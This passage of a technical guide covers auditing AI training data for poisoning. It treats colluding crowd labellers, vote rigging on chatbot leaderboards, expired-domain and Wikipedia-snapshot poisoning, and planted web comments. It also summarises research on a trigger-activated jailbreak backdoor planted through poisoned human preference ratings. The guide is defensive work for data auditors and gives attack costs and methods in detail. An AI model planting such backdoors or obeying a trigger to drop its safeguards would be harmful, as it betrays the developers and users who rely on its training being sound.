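| What the operator leaves out | Attack messages left | Score of the supplier's name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 0.93 |
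| One message | 599 | 0.93 |
| One account | 540 | 0.92 |
| Five accounts | 300 | 0.88 |
| All ten accounts | 0 | 0 |

Even an account with 60 attack messages looks harmless if the operator removes it alone and leaves the other nine. The operator sees the full effect only after removing all ten together.

For systems with many small segments, Baracaldo and colleagues propose testing each segment by adding it to a small random sample. The operator picks 10 to 20 segments, trains a model on them with and without the segment under test, and averages the results over several samples. If few accounts are fake, most samples contain none of the attacker's other accounts, so those accounts interfere less with the test. This should work against messages that do damage on their own, such as those with long word lists. It may miss a single message that mentions a supplier, because the supplier's name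 is only one of many words the filter considers.

Another version starts from the trusted set instead of a random sample. The operator trains on half the trusted examples, adds one source, and evaluates the result on the other half. Baracaldo and colleagues suggested this for heavily poisoned data but left it for future work. With this method, no other fake account can hide the effect of the one under test. However, experiments by Clarke and colleagues showed that a source that looks harmless in a small model may be harmful in the full one.

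### Testing accounts in groups

If the ten accounts in the worksheet share a payment card, the operator can treat the card as the source and remove all 600 messages at once. The best field for identifying a source is the one most likely to group all of an attacker's accounts together while including few honest accounts.

| Group accounts by | Main weakness | Personal data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up batch, such as the same hour | Misses accounts opened over several weeks | Registration time |
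| Payment method | Covers only paying customers | Card or bank details |
| Network | Groups everyone in an office or school together | Internet addresses |
| Items used in the same week | Includes genuine fans of an item | Activity already in the training data |

Baracaldo and colleagues suggest combining fields so that all examples in a segment share several values. This produces smaller segments, which helps when a large one mixes honest and bad data. When an attack is spread across many small accounts, operators need larger segments, which they can get by testing each field separately. They could also join accounts that share a value in any field, but these links can form long chains. One customer shares a network with colleagues, one of them shares a card with a spouse, and the spouse shares another network, until one group contains thousands of unrelated people.

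An attacker can also use more fake accounts than the attack needs, so that removing one group doesn't stop it. If 36 fake accounts come in three sign-up batches of 12, removing one batch leaves 24, still enough to keep the product on the shop's list. Removing two batches at a time would reveal the attack, but with 100 batches there are 4,950 pairs to test. A quicker test is to start from the product and remove everyone who first used both it and the popular item in the past month. This removes all 36 accounts if they were active in that period.

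The result is harder to interpret for a recommender than for a spam filter, though, because a recommender has no trusted set of correct answers. If the product disappears from the list, the operator knows that the group put it there, but a genuine group of fans could have done the same. The operator needs other evidence about the accounts to decide whether they are fake.

No published experiment appears to have tested removing accounts by sign-up batch, payment method or network against a coordinated attack. Operators can run this test on a copy of their own system by adding 24 or 36 fake accounts, giving them the values they expect attackers' accounts to share, and counting how many of the groupings reveal them. They also need to count how many groups of honest accounts fail the same test.

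### Limiting the privacy cost

Grouping customers by payment card or network can reveal more about them than their ratings do. A shared card may show that two customers live together, and a shared network may show where they work. This data was also collected for other purposes, such as charging customers. Operators should start with sign-up times and activity that the model already uses, and add payment or network data only if tests show that it finds attacks the other groupings miss.

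The team that tests sources needs to know which accounts share a card, but not the card number. The operator can replace each number with a code calculated using a secret key held by a different team. The same card always gives the same code, so the testing team can still group accounts. A hash without a key isn't enough to protect internet addresses. IPv4, the older but still common type, has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so anyone with the hashes could hash every address and find the ones that match.

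Permanent records conflict with deleting personal data. The NSA guidance recommends a database that only accepts additions, but notes that operators may need to delete old material. VAMP's ledger can hold just the hash of a manifest. Operators could likewise store only the hashes of provenance records permanently, and keep personal details in a separate store that allows deletion. A short record, such as a star rating, needs a random value added before hashing, or someone could guess its content and check the guess against the ledger. Deleting the random value along with the record prevents anyone from checking guesses against the hash that remains.

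The grouping codes have to last at least as long as the examples stay in the training data, which is four weeks for the invented company. Investigating an attack may require older records. Published datasets need fewer fields. The example label record in MLCommons' specification includes the annotator's gender and age, but a random annotator number is enough to group one person's labels.

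## Auditing crowd-labelled data

Crowd-labelled data gets its labels, votes or ratings from many people the developer doesn't know. If the provenance record shows which worker supplied each label, an operator can check whether a small group could have decided the answers. The audit follows the labels from the worker to the finished dataset:

| Step | What to find out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
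| Who may label | What a new account costs and what its owner has to prove | Many accounts share a payment method |
| Assignment | Whether workers can choose or skip items | Two workers label the same items far more often than chance predicts |
| Labels per item | How many workers label each item | Important items have only one label |
| Test questions | How many there are, how often they repeat and what score a worker needs | The same few questions stay in use for months |
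| Combining labels | Whether every vote counts equally | A weighted method often overrules the plain majority |
| Re-checks | Which finished labels the operator checks again | The operator checks only random items |

The 2018 survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* notes that quality checks are typically built into proprietary platforms. An operator who buys labels may therefore receive only the final answers, and should also ask for each worker's labels.

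### Who labels which items

Suppose each item gets five labels and the majority wins. Some workers collude by giving the same wrong label, and everyone else is always right. If the platform assigns items at random from a large pool of workers, the colluders hold a majority on this share of the items:

| Labels per item | 10% of workers collude | 20% collude | 40% collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 35.2% |
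| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.7% |

Collecting more labels per item helps a lot when few workers collude but very little when many do. If honest workers are wrong 10% of the time, as in the earlier example of five voters, a majority vote of five labels is wrong on 5.1% of attacked items when 10% of workers collude, and on 13.8% when 20% do.

Random assignment also prevents colluders from choosing which items they label. With five labels per item, they would need to make up half of all workers to have an even chance of deciding a particular item's label. If workers choose their own items, three accounts can decide the label of any item they like, however many honest workers the platform has. Unlimited skipping also lets colluders choose, because they can skip items until the one they want appears.

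An auditor can check whether items were assigned to workers at random. If they were, two workers who each label 250 of 10,000 items should have about six in common. If they have 60 in common, the workers are probably choosing items or the assignment software is faulty. The platform can also refuse to give the same item to two accounts that share a device or payment method.

### Hidden test questions

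Many platforms mix in test questions, often called gold questions, whose answers the operator already knows. Workers who get too many wrong lose their access or have their labels discarded. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends recording how the operator chose these questions, how often they appear and what score workers need.

A required score on test questions also excludes some honest workers. If each worker had to answer at least 20 of 25 test questions correctly, about 3% of honest workers who are right 90% of the time would fail by chance. A colluder who answers truthfully on everything except a few target items would pass unless the tests included some of those targets. Test questions should therefore resemble the items an attacker would want to change, such as reviews of the most valuable products.

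Workers can also learn to recognise the tests. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that a group can exploit the limited number of test questions by sharing information. Their system uses a browser plug-in and a shared server that infers which questions are likely to be tests. In their experiments with data from a real platform, workers who used it spent more time on the suspected tests but didn't neglect the other questions, so the quality of their work rose overall. Those workers weren't trying to poison the data, but colluders who wanted to could answer the tests correctly and lie on the rest.

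Repetition can reveal which questions are tests. As a rough example, suppose 200 workers label 10,000 items, with five labels per item, so each worker labels 250. Each also answers 25 tests from a pool of 100. If ten workers compare notes, they will find about 47 tests that at least three of them have seen, but only about 16 such ordinary items, so about three quarters of these shared questions are tests.

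The remedy is to make tests repeat no more often than ordinary items. This requires at least

number of workers × tests per worker / labels per item

different test questions. In the example, that is 200 × 25 / 5 = 1,000 questions instead of 100. Checking 1,000 answers by hand is expensive, but operators can reduce the number by giving each worker fewer tests, and can turn items they re-check in one round into tests for the next. They also need to retire old tests, or the repetition will build up over several rounds.

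### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

Majority vote counts a careless worker's label as much as an expert's. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each worker's error rates together with the true labels, without needing any known answers. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess.
2. Compare each worker's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the worker gives each label when a given label is true.
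3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be the true one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is *t* is proportional to

*p*<sub>t</sub> × π<sub>1</sub>(*t*, *l*<sub>1</sub>) × π<sub>2</sub>(*t*, *l*<sub>2</sub>) × …

Here *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of items whose true label is *t*, *l*<sub>1</sub> is the label that worker 1 gave, and π<sub>1</sub>(*t*, *l*<sub>1</sub>) is the estimated chance that worker 1 gives that label when the true label is *t*.

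If there are two equally common labels and each worker is equally accurate on both, this amounts to a weighted vote. A worker with accuracy *a* gets the weight ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, and 0 for someone who guesses. A worker who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so their vote for one label counts towards the other, and a lone saboteur who always lies makes the results more accurate.

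Colluders can do much better by labelling most items correctly. Suppose the same five people label 1,000 items. Three are honest, and each is right on 80% of the items, independently of the others. The other two always give the same answer, which is correct for 980 items and false for the 20 they target.

| | Each honest worker | Each colluder |
|---|---|---|
| Items labelled correctly | 80% | 98% |
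| Accuracy the model estimates from the majority vote | 81% | 98% |
| Weight | 1.4 | 4.0 |

Under majority vote, the colluders' label wins on a target only when at least one honest worker also gets it wrong, which happens on about 10 of the 20 targets. In the Dawid–Skene model, the colluders have a combined weight of 8.0 against 4.3 for the three honest workers, so their label wins on all 20 targets, even when all three honest workers disagree with it. In the next round, the colluders' estimated accuracy is 100%.

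The model fails here because it assumes that workers make mistakes independently. When two workers copy each other, it counts their agreement as independent evidence and raises both of their scores. An operator should therefore compare the model's answers with the plain majority vote. In this example they differ on about 18 items. About 10 of these are targets, and on the other 8 all three honest workers made a mistake. Checking the 18 items by hand would probably expose the two colluders, and the operator could then re-check everything they labelled.

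Weighted methods differ in how well they withstand dishonest workers. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) describes a test with 40 ordinary workers, 5 experts and up to 40 saboteurs. A weighted majority vote became less accurate than a plain one when saboteurs made up around 30% of the workers. Two probabilistic methods, one maximum likelihood and one Bayesian, kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35%, although their results varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs grew.

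### Colluders who blend in

Some crowds supply numbers instead of categories, such as a score for how strongly a text expresses surprise. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked two methods that combine such numbers. One of them, CRH, takes a weighted average of the workers' values for each item, then recalculates each worker's weight as

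ln(all workers' total squared distance from the averages / this worker's squared distance)

It repeats both steps until the results settle. Like Dawid–Skene, it trusts workers who stay close to the consensus.

In the strongest attack, the attacker knows the method and every honest worker's values. An optimisation procedure chooses false values that move a set of target items as far as possible, while staying within the range of the honest values for each item. On targets it can't move much, it makes the malicious workers agree with everyone else. This raises their weight, which gives their false values more influence on the remaining targets. When 20% of the workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest ones, so an operator couldn't have found them by looking for low weights.

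In one dataset, 38 people had scored 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten scores per text. Fang and colleagues added four malicious workers, about 10% of the total, and had one of them score each of 60 target texts. The average error, measured as a squared distance, rose to 93.69, so the typical target moved by about 10 points. In a plain average of eleven scores, one person would have to be more than 100 points away from the others to cause such a shift, which suggests that the weighting helped the attacker. Malicious workers who entered random values did little damage, and attackers did less damage when they could see fewer of the honest values.

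Fang and colleagues tested two defences:

- Median of weighted averages sorts the values for an item, divides them into four or five groups, calculates a weighted average in each group and takes the median of the results. Extreme values end up in the outer groups and have less influence.
- Maximising influence removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It worked better, but the operator has to know how many workers are malicious.

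Both defences reduced the damage substantially, but neither stopped large attacks. On a set of temperature forecasts, with 30% of the workers malicious, the average squared error under the median method was still 14.57, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees. The attacker had optimised the false values against the undefended methods, so an attacker who knew about the defences might do more damage.

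### Adding the auditor's own labels

If most workers are dishonest, no method can find the right answers from their labels alone. The attacker can create a group that behaves exactly like the honest one, except that it swaps the scores of good and bad items. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which group is honest.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that an auditor can work out which raters to trust by rating a small number of items. Honest raters roughly agree, so they form a large group with similar rankings. If 40% of raters are honest, at most two separate groups can be that large, and the auditor's ratings of randomly chosen items show which one to trust. Most raters label different items, so the method can't compare raters directly. It first estimates which items each rater would have ranked highest, using patterns in the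 whole table of ratings.

Let α be the share of honest raters, β the share of items the auditor wants to keep, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. With at least 99% probability, the method finds a set of items at most ε worse than the best possible set if, up to constant factors,

ratings per rater ≥ 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

auditor's ratings ≥ ln(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

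Neither number depends on the size of the dataset, as long as there are as many raters as items. If there are more items per rater, each rater has to do proportionally more work.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- Honest raters make independent mistakes.
- The platform assigns items at random.
- When the auditor considers one item clearly better than another, honest raters do too on average.
- The auditor's ratings are also independent of the others, which is easiest to ensure by collecting them last.

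Dishonest raters may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how honest raters behave.

The formulas show that the method isn't ready for practical use. If 40% of raters are honest, the auditor wants the better half of the items, and ε is 0.1, the auditor has to rate about 780 items and each rater has to rate more than 300,000. These figures are calculated with the unknown constants set to 1, and Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' workload could probably be lower. Still, halving ε multiplies that workload by 16.

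The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the chosen set. If the auditor keeps 1,000 items and ε is 0.05, an attacker could replace 50 perfect items with worthless ones. That may be harmless in a large training set, but the guarantee does not protect any single product or message.

An auditor can identify unreliable workers with fewer checks by choosing items on which workers disagree. Suppose workers fall into two groups that disagree on 1% of items. A random sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no disputed items, whereas checking ten disputed items would usually show which group is wrong. This works only if the two groups have labelled many of the same items.

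### Preference ratings for language models

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), by Rando and Tramèr, describes an attack in which a malicious annotator plants a backdoor that makes the model help with any harmful request if the prompt contains a secret trigger. Poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotations corrupted the reward model. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that is 500, which one annotator could supply in about 17 hours at two minutes each.

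Making the language model itself learn the backdoor required poisoning a larger share of the data, which Rando and Tramèr consider probably impractical. They suggest that this kind of training may be naturally robust to small amounts of poison. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples, but those examples showed the model exactly what to write, whereas a preference affects the language model only through the reward model's scores.

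This protection depends on how the developer uses the preferences. Some training methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, so the result may not apply to them. Poisoning 0.5% of the data could corrupt the reward model, which matters if the developer also uses it to select training data or evaluate other models. The experiments date from 2023, and Rando and Tramèr call for tests on larger models with better data.

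Preference data needs additional checks. An annotator who both writes prompts and rates answers can insert a trigger, so the auditor should look for unusual phrases that recur in one person's prompts. If each comparison gets only one rating, nobody can outvote a malicious annotator. Collecting five ratings for every comparison would be expensive, but the operator could get a second rating whenever someone prefers an answer that helps with a harmful request.

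### Votes that rank chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then gives each model a score, and the scores have to fit all the votes as well as possible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses, the chance that a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* is

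*e*<sup>a</sup> / (*e*<sup>a</sup> + *e*<sup>b</sup>)

An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 95% accuracy for most models, using a simple classifier based on word counts. They then simulated attacks on 1.7 million past votes. An interaction in the table is any prompt the attacker submits, even if the target model doesn't appear and the attacker doesn't vote.

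| Target model | Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but the GPT-4o result contradicts this. The number of votes needed depends on how many the model already has and how close its rivals are. With 129 models, a given model appears in only about one comparison in 65, so the attacker needs far more interactions than votes.

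Voting on every comparison is more efficient than voting only on those that include the target, because the target may also overtake a rival just above it when that rival loses to a third model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the target. Their "votes" are what Huang, Nasr and colleagues call interactions. This test assumed that the attacker always knew which models were answering. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, where the attacker had to identify them, the average gain was three to five places.

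Unlike some backdoors, this attack needs more votes as the dataset grows. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) moved many models up two or three places in a public dataset of about 100,000 votes, using fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, or 2%. The number of votes required grew roughly in proportion to the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Its rankings for narrower subjects, such as code, are based on vote counts closer to the experiment's, so they are easier to change.

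New models are also more exposed to manipulation. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes, usually more, before a model enters the ranking, and allows the site to show new models more often. Showing them more often produces a reliable score sooner, but it also lets an attacker encounter the target model in fewer interactions.

### Countermeasures against vote rigging

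Before working with the researchers, Arena had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users. It also discards votes when a model reveals its name. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) asked models who they were while collecting data for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, so that their votes would not affect the ranking. In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported that Arena was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block bots. At that time Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, and the vote-rigging studies all simulated their attacks.

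Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

accounts × price per account + interactions × cost per interaction + cost of the classifier

Without any protection, an attacker needs only one account and spends about $440, nearly all of it on the classifier. If the site allowed 100 interactions per account, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place would take 180 accounts, adding only $180 at an assumed price of $1 each. Rejecting repeated prompts looks much more effective. If the attacker has to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20, the same 18,000 interactions cost about $40,000.

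That estimate may be too high. Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it hadn't trained on. For each of three models, it correctly identified 22 to 30 of 30 real answers from the site. An attacker with such a classifier wouldn't need a new one for each prompt.

Checking votes for unusual patterns has similar limits. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each user's votes with those of normal users and caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent. Attackers who instead followed the public ranking when their target was absent looked normal. Publishing slightly altered rankings made these attackers detectable too, but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else. Min and colleagues discarded votes for any model whose chance of winning, based on past results, was below 30%, but the best attacks still moved their target up six or seven places.

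Rankings can be manipulated without any dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model, Reka Core, from 33rd to 18th place by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Every added vote copied a real one. An audit that looks only for false labels would miss this, because the attacker has changed which prompts people vote on. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group the same total weight, so that thousands of extra Hungarian prompts wouldn't count for more than a few. Balancing languages alone isn't enough, because they also found prompts that favour a model by sorting them by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, complexity or specialist knowledge.

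Companies that submit models can also influence the ranking. Adding ten copies of a model that loses to the target but beats the target's rivals raised some targets by up to 15 places. Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This cut the largest gain to 8 places but increased the average gain from 2.74 to 2.81. A simpler rule is to limit how many similar models can enter at once.

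Rigged votes can also affect models trained on the data, as well as the ranking. Arena releases some of its data publicly and shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. A developer who trains on such data should audit it like any other preference ratings, including which prompts people chose to submit.

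## Auditing openly contributed data

Anyone can add to or edit openly contributed data, such as wikis, public repositories and crawled web pages. A developer who trains on it usually has no account number or payment record for the people who wrote it, so an audit starts with how the text and images reached the training set and who could change them on the way.

| Route | How it works | Who can change the data |
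|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A program follows links and saves the pages it finds | The site's owner and anyone who can post a comment, until the program visits |
| Snapshot | A site such as Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself at intervals | Any editor, until the copying program reaches the article |
| Index of links | The publisher releases links and captions, and each user downloads the images | Whoever controls the web domain on the day of the download |
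| Repository | Contributors upload finished datasets or code | Anyone who can open an account |

The name on a repository account proves little. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) examines how poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do research. For the study, the researchers opened new accounts on data providers' platforms under pseudonyms, to keep the AI systems from recognising them and trusting the data for that reason.

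### Expired domains

Many publishers of large image datasets release only links and captions, because billions of images can take up hundreds of terabytes and the publisher may have no right to copy them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes the weakness this creates, called split-view poisoning. When a site owner stops renewing a domain name, anyone can register it and put new images at the old links. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images instead of the ones the publisher saw.

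Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. The last column below is calculated from their percentages, which are lower limits.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys | Images that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
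| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. New datasets are exposed too. When COYO-700M was released, some of its images were already on expired domains that were cheap to buy, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

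People also still download old datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error message instead of images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test the effect, the researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image classifier on it. An attacker can't change the captions, so the researchers chose 1,000 links whose captions already contained a target word, such as "apple", and replaced the image at each link with the same unrelated picture. They did this for ten pictures, and the classifier gave six of them the wrong label. In a second test, an image safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The copies of each picture made up 0.00025% of the dataset, all on domains that together cost no more than $1,000.

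### Hashes for linked images

A publisher can prevent this attack by storing a SHA-256 hash of each image next to its link, so the download program can discard any image that has changed. Carlini and colleagues proposed this to the publishers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. They also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests they received.

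Checking images against their original hashes is optional because it throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched. Site owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a harmful image to match one.

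Other publishers haven't followed. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. An auditor should also find out what a hash covers and whether anyone checks it:

- LAION-5B first came with hashes of the links and captions, which reveal nothing about a changed image. A dataset can have the same gap if its only hash is for the index file.
- PubFig and FaceScrub, two face datasets, include image hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verifies them.
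- A hash protects only the version that someone had when they calculated it. Nobody kept the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download and could match images that an attacker had already replaced.

### Edits caught in a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do keeps the vandalized version permanently. Twice a month, a program copies the English Wikipedia in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict to within about an hour when the program would copy a given article. Roughly 32% of the edits that volunteers undo stay up longer than that.

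They combined the two measurements for each article and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into at least 6.5% of articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that limits on editing speed and bans would keep a real attacker well below this figure. At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits in a day, which administrators would probably notice, though a handful of edits to chosen articles would be much harder to spot.

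Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed, because copying them takes less time and is easier to predict. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, could copy articles in random order. Carlini and colleagues calculate that this would protect 89.5% of articles if copying took 24 hours, since a bad edit stays up for 2.5 hours on average. The 10.5% left exposed is higher than their 6.5% estimate for the current system, but that estimate is deliberately low, so comparing the two doesn't show how much random order would help.

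Delaying a snapshot's release has clearer benefits. Of the edits that volunteers eventually undo, about half are undone within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day and applying the corrections made in that time would therefore remove about four fifths of the vandalism that would remain after a five-minute wait. The corrections should come only from trusted moderators, or attackers could use the waiting period to delete good text.

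Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots. A snapshot may still include edits made just before it was taken. Operators can filter out recent edits themselves, because Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit.

### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent public collection of training text, and most of the rest comes from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders could get poisoned text into the Common Crawl portion by posting comments. The researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of 181,857 crawled pages, then ran the pages through Dolma 3's processing steps. The last column shows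 what would remain of a million crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

A poisoned comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of pages. An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore need about 190,000 of them to place 250 comments. But an attacker can see which pages have comments, and would need only about 6,300 of those. The true number may be higher, because some sites block bots or require a login, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites. They also tested only one set of filters.

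The comparison with the 250-document backdoor is also loose, because 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much text. The documents averaged about 1,700 tokens each, and the comments averaged 37.5 words.

To measure the effect of such comments on a model, Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that praised one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens raised the preference for the promoted brand from 52.5% to 63.7%. By a rough count, that is 10,000 comments in the training set, which would require posting about 260,000. After the model was trained as an assistant, the gap between it and a clean model shrank to 2.3 percentage points, which may be noise because the test used only three pairs of brands.

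The filters removed poisoned comments only slightly more often than ordinary ones, with 5.5% of poisoned comments passing compared with 7.2% of ordinary ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. Advertisements were harmless in the same tests because the text that crawlers save doesn't include their content.

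### A procedure for open data

Operators can combine the defences in this order:

1. When collecting links, save a hash of the content behind each one, and set aside anything that no longer matches. An image on a domain that still has the same owner may be worth a second look.
2. Hold each snapshot for at least a day before using it, or copy pages in random order.
3. Use the newest revision of each wiki article that has survived for a set time, such as a week. Busy articles may never stay unchanged that long, so it is better to measure how long each passage has survived.
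4. Separate comments from the main text of each page. Give less weight to comments from sites that let anyone post without logging in, and to those that first appeared since the last crawl.
5. Limit how many examples any one domain or account can supply.
6. Remove near-duplicates, comparing passages as well as whole pages.
7. Store the rejected material separately, with its source and the reason for rejecting it.

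Limiting how many images training uses from each domain raises the cost of some attacks more than others. If a domain costs $10 a year, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 by buying six domains that host 6,800 images each. With a limit of 100 images per domain, the attacker would need 408 domains, at a cost of about $4,080. But the attack that changed one picture's label used only 1,000 images, so ten domains for $100 would be enough if the images on them had suitable captions. The limit also doesn't stop an attacker who spreads comments over thousands of sites, and it discards good data from large legitimate sites unless the operator exempts sites that have been reviewed.

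Removing duplicate pages didn't stop any of the poisoned comments in Graf and colleagues' tests, probably because each comment was a small part of a different page. Comparing the comments themselves would catch repeated text, but an attacker can use a language model to reword each copy.

Rejected material is useful because a filter may catch only part of a campaign. If it removes 200 comments that promote one brand and misses 50, auditors can use the 200 to work out what to search for in the remaining data. They can also check the rejected material to see whether the filter removes too many honest contributions, such as those in a dialect it handles badly.

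### How many documents to read

Filters can't recognise every kind of poison, so someone also has to read part of the data. If *b* of *N* documents are bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen documents include none of them is about (1 − *b*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* ≈ 3 × *N* / *b*

For 250 bad documents among a billion, that is 12 million documents. Reading them at one minute each would take one person 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work.

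An auditor can read far fewer documents by sampling the places where an attacker was most likely to write. The table assumes that all 250 bad documents are pages with planted comments. Graf and colleagues measured the 3.4% figure, and the other quantities are invented.

| Where the auditor looks | Documents to choose from | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 1 billion | 12 million |
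| Pages with comments | 34 million | 410,000 |
| Pages whose comments are new since the last crawl, assumed to be a tenth of those | 3.4 million | 41,000 |
| One page from each group of similar new comments, assuming 2,000 groups | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Each step relies on a guess about the attacker. Sampling by source misses poison that arrived another way, such as through an expired domain. Sampling by recency misses comments that were already in the previous crawl, and grouping misses comments that an attacker has reworded enough to look unrelated. If only half the bad documents are in the chosen part, the auditor has to read twice as many documents as if all of them were, and if none are, the auditor will find nothing there. The auditor should therefore spend part of the effort on a random sample of everything else.

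A reader may also see a poisoned document without recognising it. For example, a comment that calls one car more comfortable than another looks normal on its own. If a reader recognises one poisoned document in five, the sample has to be five times as large. Programs can help because they can check all billion documents for patterns, such as a rare phrase that appears on hundreds of unrelated sites.

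Carlini and colleagues combined two signals in this way to search for real split-view attacks. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed, far too many to inspect, so they looked for domains that had changed both their images and their owners. In CC-3M, only one domain remained once they ignored small image changes, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They also checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. This doesn't rule out attacks on the millions of domains they didn't check.

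### Poison Fountain

Some people now poison web data openly. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that started in January 2026 and asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's stated aim, according to its website, is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

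Nobody has shown how many sites take part or whether the code has harmed any model. The aim is to make models worse at programming in general, so the effect probably depends on the share of training code that is faulty.

A crawler can record which page led it to each document. If thousands of unrelated sites link to code from the same few places, an auditor can examine that code as one source. Checking comments wouldn't help, since the site owners take part willingly. Running the code would expose programs that crash, but finding logic errors requires tests that specify the correct result.

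### The Pravda network

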